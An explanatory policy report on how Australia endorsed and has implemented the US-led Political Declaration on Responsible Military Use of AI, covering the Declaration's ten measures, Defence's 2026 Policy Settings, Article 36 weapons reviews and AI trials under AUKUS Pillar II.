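# Australia and the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

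## What the Declaration says and how Australia joined it

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (the Declaration) is a short statement of how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States wrote it, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It is not a treaty and creates no legal duties. Australia was among the first states to join. Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Defence Richard Marles, Foreign Minister Penny Wong, and Minister for Industry and Science Ed Husic announced the decision on 3 November 2023.

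The Australian Government's joint ministerial release, *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023), described practical measures to keep military AI consistent with international law, train people adequately and employ safeguards. Wong linked the decision to Australia's wish for a region that is stable and "respectful of sovereignty". Marles promised that Australia would "continue to engage actively in the international agenda". The ministers did not say when the measures would be carried out or which office would do it. They also did not mention that endorsing states undertake to release information about their progress, the commitment that people outside government can most easily check.

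The Political Declaration is easy to confuse with the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia signed the same week, when Marles and Husic were in Britain for the UK's AI Safety Summit of 1 and 2 November. The Bletchley Declaration mainly concerns civilian AI. Its signatories recognised that the most advanced models could pose risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and misinformation, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. China and Israel signed it but had not joined the military declaration, InnovationAus reported at the time in *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms*. Marles told reporters at the summit that the use of AI in defence must not undermine Australia's obligations under international treaties.

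### What kind of commitment it is

A government that endorses a political declaration only states publicly what it intends to do. If it then does something else, it risks at most its reputation and its partners' trust. A state that breaks a treaty, by contrast, violates international law, and other states can demand that it stop or make amends. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration neither changes the endorsing states' existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had worked on the text, and Chris Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. Their commentary is a useful guide to what the drafters meant, but they wrote it partly to promote the Declaration.

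International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, does bind states and limits how they fight wars. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must take precautions to spare civilians. Steene and Jenks point out that these fundamental principles are customary law, so they bind every state regardless of which treaties it has joined. The same rules apply when a commander uses software to help pick targets.

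The drafters defined AI loosely, as a machine's capacity to do work that normally takes human intelligence, such as spotting patterns or making predictions. They treated autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. They also acknowledged that people interpret both terms in different ways. The resulting scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks insist that "military AI capabilities" covers not just autonomous weapons but also intelligence analysis, decision aids, payroll, recruitment and promotion. An endorsing state's commitments therefore apply to its personnel software as well as its drones.

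### The ten measures

The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is two pages long in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its measures are lettered A to J, and each begins with "States should".

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations adopt the principles and put them into practice. Under Measure B, they should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires such reviews for new weapons. Steene and Jenks list training in the law and channels for reporting violations as other appropriate steps. Under the same measure, states should also consider how AI could help them protect civilians better.

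Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Measure C does not cover the use of AI in operations, which other measures address. The American model is a Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. With some exceptions, it requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

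Under Measure D, states should take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". The measure specifies "unintended" because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army might build a promotion tool that favours people with language skills. Measure E is the vaguest of the ten. It says relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care".

Under Measure F, a state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to see and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind its AI systems. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that this gives no access to anyone outside the defence establishment, so a defence ministry could satisfy F without publishing anything. Measure G covers training. People who use AI systems, or approve their use, should understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context, and guard against automation bias, the habit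 of trusting a machine too much and accepting its recommendations without proper scrutiny.

A system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" (Measure H), and states should test it rigorously within those uses and throughout its life (Measure I). Measure I depends on H because testers would hardly know what to test for without defined uses. If a system keeps learning in service, states should also make sure, for example by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not degraded.

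Measure J concerns safeguards against failure, for example the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Such a safeguard may itself be autonomous. Steene and Jenks give the example of space-launch vehicles whose AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct sequences react much faster than manual monitoring would allow.

### The six promises, and what is missing

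After the measures comes a list of things that the endorsing states "will" do, a firmer verb than "should". They will:

- implement the measures;
- make their commitment public and "release appropriate information" about implementation;
- support other efforts towards responsible and lawful military AI;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote the measures, refine them and add others where they see fit;
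- engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

The first two matter most for judging any single country, but even they leave governments a great deal of discretion. The text sets no deadline or reporting format, names no body to receive reports, and lets each government decide what information is "appropriate". Either a one-page policy statement or a detailed account of tests and legal reviews might be enough.

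Unlike a strong arms control treaty, the Declaration also bans no weapon, provides for no inspection or other verification, and sets no penalty for a state that ignores its measures. The drafters left these out deliberately. The US approach of "responsible AI" is meant to let militaries use AI within limits, whereas many other states want binding rules on autonomous weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey for the American Society of International Law, quotes an official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots who called the first version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

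### How the text changed during 2023

Much of the Declaration's content began as American defence policy. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO has a similar set. The State Department turned this material into a draft declaration of twelve practices and released it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first REAIM summit on military AI. By October, the United States had still not announced any endorsing states, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*.

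The version that Australia and the others endorsed in November had ten measures. Two of the original twelve practices had gone from the list: the one on nuclear weapons, which disappeared, and the one on continued discussions, which moved into the promises. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, wrote that the drafters had abandoned the commitment to keep talking, but the final text still contains it. Other changes show up when the final wording is set beside the draft practices in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*:

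| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Final text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| Lawful use | "Effective steps" | "Appropriate steps" |
| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement | Adopt and implement |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Those words are gone |
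| Deactivation | An ability that states should design into systems | One example of a suitable safeguard |
| Auditing | Auditable | Transparent and auditable, to defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | A risk that training should reduce |
| Exports of military AI | A topic for further discussion | No mention |

Depp's view that every change except the nuclear one was either an improvement or trivial seems too generous. The additions on automation bias and transparency are improvements, but the drafters also removed the phrase about human judgment and made deactivation an example rather than a design requirement. They also replaced the duty to publish principles with a looser promise to release "appropriate information", a change that matters particularly for Australia.

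The nuclear clause was dropped because some states feared that agreeing to limits on how nuclear weapons are controlled would look like accepting the weapons themselves. Palayer and Bruun give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so they don't independently confirm it. The United States, Britain and France have kept the commitment in a separate joint statement. Australia has no nuclear weapons, so the deletion did not change what its own forces would have to do.

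### Who endorsed it, and when

The official list in the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) names 31 states, including Australia, that had joined the United States in endorsing the Declaration by 1 November 2023. Australia's ministers made their own announcement two days later. Reports give the number of endorsers as either 31 or 32, depending on whether they count the United States.

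The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 46 endorsing states as of 13 November, including the United States. The fourteen newcomers included Austria, the Netherlands, South Korea and Türkiye. A Pentagon news article of 22 November, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), put the total at 47 but listed no countries, so 46 is the safer figure. Japan, Singapore and South Korea are the only other states from Australia's region on the State Department's list, which does not include New Zealand.

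Fifty-four states had endorsed the Declaration by March 2024, and 58 had by the end of that year. Israel appears to have joined later, as it told the UN in 2025 that it had "recently endorsed" the Declaration.

### The 2024 plenary and the silence after it

The endorsing states first met on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. CISSM, the university's security studies centre, co-hosted the meeting. Its *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* reports that 161 representatives from 60 countries attended in person or online. US officials told Breaking Defense that 46 of the 54 states that had endorsed by then took part, and that the other 14 countries came as observers (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*).

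The delegates set up three working groups for the following year and divided nearly the whole Declaration among them:

- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H to J).
- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took care, auditing and training (E to G).
- Oversight, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, senior officials and bias (B to D).

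Australia led none of the groups. The organisers encouraged every interested endorser to take part, but neither CISSM nor Breaking Defense lists members beyond the leaders or mentions Australia among those who spoke, so it is unclear whether Australia joined a group. This is hard to find out because governments could talk to one another behind closed doors, which is partly why US officials valued the process.

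A second plenary was due in 2025, but there is no sign that it took place. The last activity on public record appears to be a UN side event on 29 October 2024. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* described it as a chance to hear how the endorsing states were putting principles into practice. An analysis on the law site Just Security says "the process stopped" after the change of administration in Washington in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from February 2026, referred to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and suggested that the REAIM summits might absorb it.

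The Trump administration is not known to have either reaffirmed the Declaration or withdrawn from it. It opposes working with international bodies on frameworks for AI but still talks to allies about particular issues, according to a senior State Department official in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Its domestic policy has moved somewhat closer to the Declaration's substance. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI across the US national security agencies, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This requirement is close to measure I, but it applies only to US agencies, and Klare reports no link to the Declaration.

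The practical effect on Australia is limited. Each endorsing state is separately responsible for implementing the measures and releasing information, so Australia can keep both promises without another meeting. The promise to continue discussions is harder to keep while nobody convenes them.

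## How the Department of Defence has carried out the commitment

The Department of Defence released its main response to the Declaration in March 2026, more than two years after Australia endorsed the text. The eleven-page document, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (the Policy Settings), carries a 2025 copyright date. Defence states in the Policy Settings that they implement Australia's commitments under the Declaration and the texts of the first two REAIM summits.

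Until then, outsiders had little information about how Defence was carrying out the commitment. Lauren Sanders, a lawyer and former Army officer, pointed out in April 2024 that many other states and NATO had listed their principles for military AI, while Australia had yet to publish any (Sanders, 2024, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*). The Law and Future of War Research Group told a parliamentary committee that Defence's AI policy was "confused and convoluted" and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. Sanders worked on a University of Queensland project with nearly the same name as the group, so the two complaints may not be independent. Civilian agencies have had an AI policy since September 2024, but it exempts the defence portfolio. The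 Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) kept that exemption when it revised the policy.

The Australian Government's fullest statement in this period was *Australia’s Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report* (2025), dated 7 August. The government wrote that it was strengthening its existing governance of military AI, and that technical, legal and doctrinal controls already applied to all defence technologies. It promised not to deploy a capability that it could not use lawfully. It also called REAIM and the Declaration "preeminent forums", although the Declaration's own meetings appear to have stopped by then. The submission counts towards the promise to release information, but it lists kinds of control without showing how they worked for any particular system. It probably also came too late for the report it was responding to, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the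 military domain* (2025), which is dated 5 June.

Much of the work that Australia can cite is older than the Declaration. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists an Australian paper on weapons reviews, submitted to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. Australia sent the group another paper, on human control, in 2019. Defence issued an instruction on legal reviews in 2020 and a report on ethical AI in 2021, and it held its first expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons in March 2023. The Defence AI Centre dates from 2024, but Defence does not attribute its creation to the Declaration. The Policy Settings are therefore the one clear product of the commitment, though the REAIM texts also contributed to them.

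### What the Policy Settings require

Defence sets three requirements for its use of AI:

- **Lawfulness.** AI must comply with Australian law and with international obligations, including international humanitarian law and human rights law, from research through to decommissioning.
- **Values-based principles.** There are five: accountability, mitigation of bias and harm, explainability, attention to the effects on people, and reliability and security.
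- **Proportionate controls.** Staff must apply testing, training, procedures and after-action evaluation according to the risk, so a targeting aid should face much more scrutiny than a rostering tool.

The most concrete provision concerns the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI capability at its current stage. A capability manager or a design authority might hold this role. The role passes to another official as the system moves between stages, for example from acquisition into service. Before each handover, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Defence must document the transfer. If testers found that an image classifier performed badly in smoke, the next officer should know this before taking over. Officers may delegate tasks, but they stay accountable, and nobody can transfer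 accountability to a machine.

This arrangement resembles the "system of control" that Australia described to the expert group in 2019. Sanders uses a soldier's rifle as an example. The government decides to buy it, testers check that it performs as expected, the soldier learns to use it, and commanders limit when the soldier may fire. Human control comes from all these steps together. On this view, an autonomous weapon could lawfully strike without anyone intervening after the decision to deploy it.

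Sanders found the idea useful but saw two weaknesses. The first was that it mostly redescribed how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so an organisation could adopt it superficially. Sanders wrote that Australia still had to "fill in those blanks" with specific legal standards, which the Policy Settings do not supply. The second was that it could spread accountability so widely that everyone assumed legal compliance was someone else's job. The documented handover addresses this problem fairly directly.

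The Accountable Officer must also make sure each system has an appropriate control model, meaning how people and the system interact. A human might approve each action or only supervise, people and machines might work as a team, or machines might work with one another. Defence says the choice depends on the technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations. Defence sets no minimum level of human involvement for any class of system, including weapons.

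The Policy Settings cover both warfighting and support functions and expressly include frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. They apply to the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF), the Australian Submarine Agency and two intelligence organisations within the department. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, follows its own ethical AI framework instead.

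The Defence AI Centre coordinates this work. Its responsibilities include AI strategy, building a professional workforce and developing ways to monitor compliance. Defence also expects it to accelerate the use of AI, so the same office promotes the technology and helps oversee it. Outside oversight comes from existing bodies such as parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General.

### The ten measures compared

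The table compares each measure of the Declaration with the closest passage in the published policy. "Met in words" means only that Defence has written down an equivalent duty.

| Measure | Nearest passage in the Policy Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt and implement principles | Five principles for the department, the ADF and the Submarine Agency | Met in words |
| B. Lawful use; consider using AI to protect civilians | Compliance with international humanitarian law, and Article 36 reviews; nothing on using AI to protect civilians | Partly met |
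| C. Senior oversight of high-consequence systems | An Accountable Officer for each capability; no minimum rank or special senior review | Partly met |
| D. Minimise unintended bias | Designs must let staff detect, correct and mitigate bias that they can reasonably anticipate | Met in words |
| E. Appropriate care | Personnel must exercise "informed judgement and care" | Met in words |
| F. Methods, data and documents open to audit by defence personnel | Traceable inputs and outputs, and documented risks; nothing on auditing data sources or design procedures | Partly met |
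| G. Training, including against automation bias | User training that matches the risk; no mention of automation bias | Partly met |
| H. Well-defined uses | Reliable performance "against well-defined use cases" | Met in words |
| I. Lifelong testing; checks on self-learning systems | Testing and ongoing assurance; no specific rule for systems that learn in service | Partly met |
| J. Safeguards against failure, such as deactivation | "Provisions for the risk of failure" and post-incident reviews; no mention of deactivation | Partly met |

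No measure is wholly absent. Defence tended to take over the general duty in a measure and leave out the specific part.

Steene and Jenks explain that Measure C calls on senior officials to oversee military AI specifically, beyond their general oversight of the defence establishment. Some Accountable Officers may well be senior, but the published text does not require higher-level approval for riskier systems.

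The omission of automation bias matters because the policy relies heavily on human judgement, and a person who approves whatever the machine recommends adds little control. Measure G also covers people who approve the use of AI, such as commanders, but Defence's sentence on training mentions only users.

On measure I, Defence adopted an international definition of AI under which systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment", so the drafters had learning systems in mind. But they wrote no equivalent of the Declaration's check that critical safety features have not degraded. The phrase "ongoing assurance" could cover such a check but does not mention one. Measure J is a close call. It mentions deactivation only as an example, so a generous reader could mark it as met. The gap on civilians may be a drafting oversight, since Australia told the UN in 2025 that AI could improve precision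 and reduce harm to civilians.

Internal rules may fill some of these holes. Defence has detailed rules that it does not advertise, as its procedure for reviewing weapons shows.

### How an Article 36 review works

An Article 36 review must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), which Defence released heavily redacted after a freedom of information request, requires staff to involve Defence's lawyers when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new or "materially modified" weapon, including at every formal decision gate in the project. The weapon must undergo legal review before it enters service. The instruction was due to expire in July 2023, but the Policy Settings restate the treaty duty and tell staff to seek legal advice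 as early as possible about AI in a weapon system.

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the traditional review in four parts. Both were Army legal officers writing in a personal capacity. The reviewer asks:

1. Does the object need a review at all, and what is its normal or expected use?
2. Does a particular treaty or customary rule prohibit or restrict it?
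3. Would it cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects?
4. Do other considerations of law or policy apply, such as the principles of humanity that protect people where no treaty rule exists?

For the second question, the redacted release lists eighteen treaties and declarations for the reviewer to check, from an 1868 ban on small exploding projectiles to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The reviewer then generally recommends that the government treat the weapon as lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions on its use.

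An ordinary weapon usually needs no further review unless somebody modifies it. A reviewer of a machine gun assumes that the soldier firing it will obey the law, so the review does not cover how the soldier tells civilians from combatants. The reviewer cannot make that assumption about an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. If the same gun defends a position by itself, the reviewer has to examine whether the system can distinguish civilians from combatants and spare enemies who have surrendered or can no longer fight.

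Sanders and Copeland suggest testing each relevant rule against the conditions the system might meet, including light, distance and terrain. In their example, a drone can identify a military target to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres when smoke or cloud is in the way. The reviewers would recommend restrictions to match. They also have to decide what the required standard is. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked for a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful, but a government might set a higher standard for a machine.

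Systems that learn are harder still to review, because they may change between legal approval and use in battle. Each change a system makes to how it operates can require another review, possibly throughout its service life. Sanders and Copeland propose quick reviews in the field for small changes and analysis at the strategic level of government for big ones, such as the introduction of machine learning. The Policy Settings allow for reviews "as required throughout the technology life cycle" but do not specify how much a system must change before it needs a new one. There is a separate dispute over whether reviews under existing law are enough for autonomous weapons.

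### The three expert meetings

Australia has raised these problems with other governments. The ADF convened the first expert meeting in Sydney from 28 to 30 March 2023. Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski recount in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) that participants expanded eighteen points, drawn from submissions to the expert group, into thirty "elements of possible good practice". Participants also identified difficulties, including how to decide which modifications need a new review and where a weapons review ends and legal advice during operations begins.

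Damian Copeland, by then a colonel, chaired the second meeting in Sydney from 16 to 18 April 2024. Experts attended from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments described their own practices and discussed matters such as the security of autonomous weapons and the role of industry. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that legal reviews remain "far from universal". The states at the meeting were not the hardest to persuade to carry them out.

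The Australian Government and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security convened the third meeting in Geneva on 10 and 11 March 2025 to improve national reviews through voluntary sharing. Officials presented their countries' practices on the first day, and the participants also considered work by the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society and academics. The published summary of *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes this exchange but reports no agreed conclusions. Australia has also contributed to a UN portal where states can share information about their reviews.

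All this fits the Declaration's commitment to promote its measures, though the series began before Australia endorsed the text and might well have continued without it. Australia has shared its methods, but it does not appear to have published the outcome of any review of an AI-enabled weapon.

### Criticism from two directions

The first complaint about the Policy Settings was that they contain too little. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) described them as closer to "a statement of intent". Defence had not explained how the Army, Navy and Air Force would carry out the requirements, how it would test AI that behaves unpredictably in the field, or what resources and reporting it planned. Britain has appointed responsible AI officers in each component of its defence ministry and published a progress report in 2025. The United States adopted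 principles in 2020 and a detailed implementation strategy in 2022, although its strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed and lethality. The Conversation welcomed the commitment to Article 36 reviews as something few states have enacted, but that commitment comes mostly from the older treaty duty and the 2020 instruction.

Aina Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, argues in The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) that spending is outpacing governance. The article cites planned capability investment of about A$425 billion by 2035–36. This covers the whole force, but almost all of it involves AI. Several of the projects aim to shorten the time between detecting a threat and responding. Turillazzi warns that in a crisis this speed could push leaders towards escalation before they have a full picture, while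 pressure makes operators more prone to automation bias.

Turillazzi's article proposes points at which a system must wait for human review, and a way to audit high-stakes decisions that people make with AI. The policy brief behind it, Turillazzi's *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, adds a "slow mode" that requires stronger evidence, records of the model version and assumptions behind key outputs, and a public statement of what Australia will not automate. These are practical ways to fill the gaps under measures C, F and G. However, the article wrongly derives a duty of human judgement in targeting from Article 36, which concerns the review of weapons.

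Similar concerns have come from within the Army's research programme. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*, based on research finished in late 2024, found little policy or governance material to help commanders decide when to use AI on land. Its author offered them some considerations but stressed that these were not official guidance. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the same centre, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether existing technical safeguards are sufficient.

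*Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), by an industry author in The Strategist, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Electromagnetic warfare (EW) includes jamming the radio links that control enemy drones. Traditional equipment compares signals with a stored library of threats, whereas "cognitive" systems learn in the field and choose responses to signals they have never encountered. Defence requires the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The article argues that nobody can meet this standard for a system that keeps learning, so officials who are personally accountable will avoid fielding one. It accepts the standard for AI that helps to kill people, but argues that accountability for jammers, whose effects are reversible, should rest on how rigorously they are tested and how human supervision is structured.

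The author's company works on this technology and would gain from looser rules, but the objection has some basis in the text. Defence scales its controls to the risk, while the traceability principle is an unqualified "must". Whether a cognitive jammer can comply depends on what "traceable" means. If staff have to follow a signal through every parameter of a model, jammers fail the requirement, and so do the frontier models that the policy expressly covers. A jammer could pass if staff only need a log of what the system received, what it did and which software version was running. Defence has not published a definition, so both groups of critics are partly objecting to the same lack of guidance.

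Defence does not appear to have answered either camp directly. Its closest reply is an August 2026 interview with its chief data integration officer, Paul Robards, and Andrew Seedhouse, who heads a division covering space, intelligence and cyber. According to Veñegas's summary in *From hardware to algorithms*, their position is that officers remain personally accountable for all decisions, and that AI offers them options they can trace back to the source data. This seems closer to the looser meaning of traceability. Experimental systems also run on test ranges with physical limiters, the sort of safeguard measure J calls for, so practice may be ahead of the published policy. But the two officials mainly described AI as an aid to a commander, which does not explain what happens when a jammer has to respond before anyone can be consulted.

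In April 2026 the Policy Settings were the only resource on the Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence* page, and Defence does not appear to have published any guidance on implementing them since. It has said it will update the settings as technology and government policy change, but has not given a date.

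## Military AI under AUKUS and at the REAIM summits

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Under Pillar II, the partners develop other advanced technologies together. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists six areas: quantum, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, hypersonics, and autonomy and AI. All three governments endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, so Pillar II is a good place to see whether they apply its commitments to the software they share.

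A working group on AI and autonomy coordinates this part of Pillar II. Nicastro (2024) writes in *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, a briefing for the US Congress, that the group aims to make decisions faster and more precise and to defend against other countries' AI. The group's main project is Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), which the three governments said in December 2023 would improve force protection, precision targeting and surveillance. The UK Ministry of Defence (2026) told Parliament in June that the partners had also tested early versions of an "AUKUS AI Toolbox" for quickly training, retraining and sharing models.

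### The 2023 trial and what came after

The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, England, about six months before Australia endorsed the Declaration. They tested whether one country's drones could run AI models built by all three countries to spot military vehicles.

Robert Hunjet of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group told Powell, in *New global frictions drive push to AI world*, that the scientists first pooled overhead images and photographs of land vehicles and trained recognition models on them. They then loaded the models onto one another's aircraft, including Australia's Insitu CT220 and Britain's Blue Bear Ghost. The vehicles on the ground included a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a hired self-propelled gun and a BMP OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. When the teams needed the drones to find something new,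 they retrained the models, sent the updates to aircraft already in flight and shared them with the other two countries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) reports that more than 70 military staff, civilians and contractors took part.

The governments reported that retraining models in flight and exchanging them between the partners were both world firsts. They published no detection rates, false alarm counts or comparison with people watching the same footage. Hunjet said only that the teams could quickly produce models for objects they had been unable to detect before. This is decent evidence that the exchange worked technically, but outsiders can't tell from it how often the models were right. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) described the flights as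 a surveillance mission, and there is no sign that the drones carried weapons.

Later trials put the technology into harder conditions:

- **Late 2023, South Australia.** The partners attacked autonomous ground vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their navigation, to find the weak points.
- **February and March 2024, United States.** Drones from all three countries shared the same airspace during a US Army exercise while a joint team retrained their models. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which took part, reported "significant improvements" since 2023, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*.
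- **July 2025, Exercise Talisman Sabre.** An Australian P-8 patrol aircraft ran AUKUS algorithms for the first time. They helped its crew process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.
- **Late 2025, off Australia's east coast.** The partners tried out about 30 industry products, including an Australian one-way attack munition, in an exercise called Maritime Big Play.
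- **2026, Salisbury Plain.** Soldiers flew up to six drones at once, where earlier exercises had used two, to search woodland for targets.
- **October 2026, off Southern California.** The partners tested autonomous and crewed vessels together, as Singsit (2026), in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, reported.

The woodland trial shows most clearly how a soldier uses such a system. The Australian Department of Defence reported in *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) that the drones were "autonomously picking out targets". But Lance Corporal Kai Smith, the Australian drone operator it interviewed, described a more modest process in which the drones flew to an area, divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent pictures back to a person. He called the software "pretty simple". The models improved through repeated rounds of identification and confirmation,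 but Defence again gave no figures.

### Where Pillar II stands in late 2026

The Trump administration reviewed AUKUS in 2025, which raised fears in London and Canberra that it would scrap the agreement. The Pentagon endorsed AUKUS in December after a five-month review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Endorses Aukus Security Pact After Five-Month Review* (2025). It had not published the review when Exchange Monitor's *Pentagon completes AUKUS review, says agreement can move ‘full steam ahead’* (2025) appeared a few days later, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers had considered rules for AI. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025), the ministers said they wanted to speed up Pillar II projects, with a focus on "near-term warfighting objectives".

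On 30 May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers announced the first "signature project", a set of payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, promised more than £150 million for the project and admitted that on AUKUS "we talked too much and delivered too little", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026). Some commentators call the payloads AI-enabled, although the ministers did not. Vehicles that work underwater for long periods will presumably need a good deal of autonomy.

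David Nockels, the official who leads Pillar II in Australia, rejects the complaint that it has delivered nothing. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), he said that much of the work is classified, and he listed the achievements that are not. Nearly all the military technology items on that list are trials and exercises. Bryce Barros identifies this weakness in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a policy brief from the Australian think tank ASPI. Barros argues that a successful experiment gives soldiers nothing to use unless it leads to decisions about buying and fielding, and proposes measuring the time from an agreed need to first use. For example, the partners announced in December 2023 that they would deploy common algorithms on the P-8 aircraft, and Australia first flew with them nineteen months later, in an exercise.

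According to Shephard's *Five years on*, the governments had not said by October what would follow the undersea project. Pillar II has therefore survived the review with funding and a delivery date for one project, and public information suggests its AI work is still mostly experimental.

### No AUKUS rule on responsible AI

No published AUKUS document appears to mention the Declaration or bind the partners to its measures. The ministers' statements of December 2025 and May 2026 do not discuss responsible AI, and neither does Defence's public page on Pillar II. The British and American announcements of the 2023 trial come closest, referring to "the shared values of safe and responsible AI", but they do not specify what those values require.

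The agreement that governs RAAIT could contain a more detailed commitment. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a British minister told Parliament that the agreement aims to let the partners carry out complex operations with AI "with greater trust, operational effectiveness, and resilience". Trust and resilience overlap with the Declaration's measures on testing and safeguards. But these are aims for the technology, and it is unclear from the minister's description whether the agreement also sets conditions on how the technology is used.

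Each government has endorsed the Declaration separately and should apply it to whatever its own forces use, so the gap matters more when one country supplies a system to another. Under Measure F, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its AI, but the measure does not entitle an Australian auditor to see the training data behind an American model. Australia could insist on access before accepting a tool, and may well do so privately, but it has not published such a condition.

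The campaign group Digital Rights Watch asks in *Questions to be answered on AUKUS Pillar II* (2026) whether the government would tell Australians if their personal information was used to train military models, and whether Australia could limit how its partners or their contractors use that information.

### Answering for an ally's tool

An Australian commander who approves a strike is responsible for it under Australian law, regardless of who built the software that suggested the target. The Accountable Officer rule in the Policy Settings does not change this. It makes an Australian official responsible for a capability, but when an ally supplies the system, that official may know only what the ally has shared about how it was trained and where it fails.

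A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical targeting decision at night in a coalition headquarters. An ally's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence team has spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements, but the Australian commander has never met them. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are operating to the ally's standard or Australia's.

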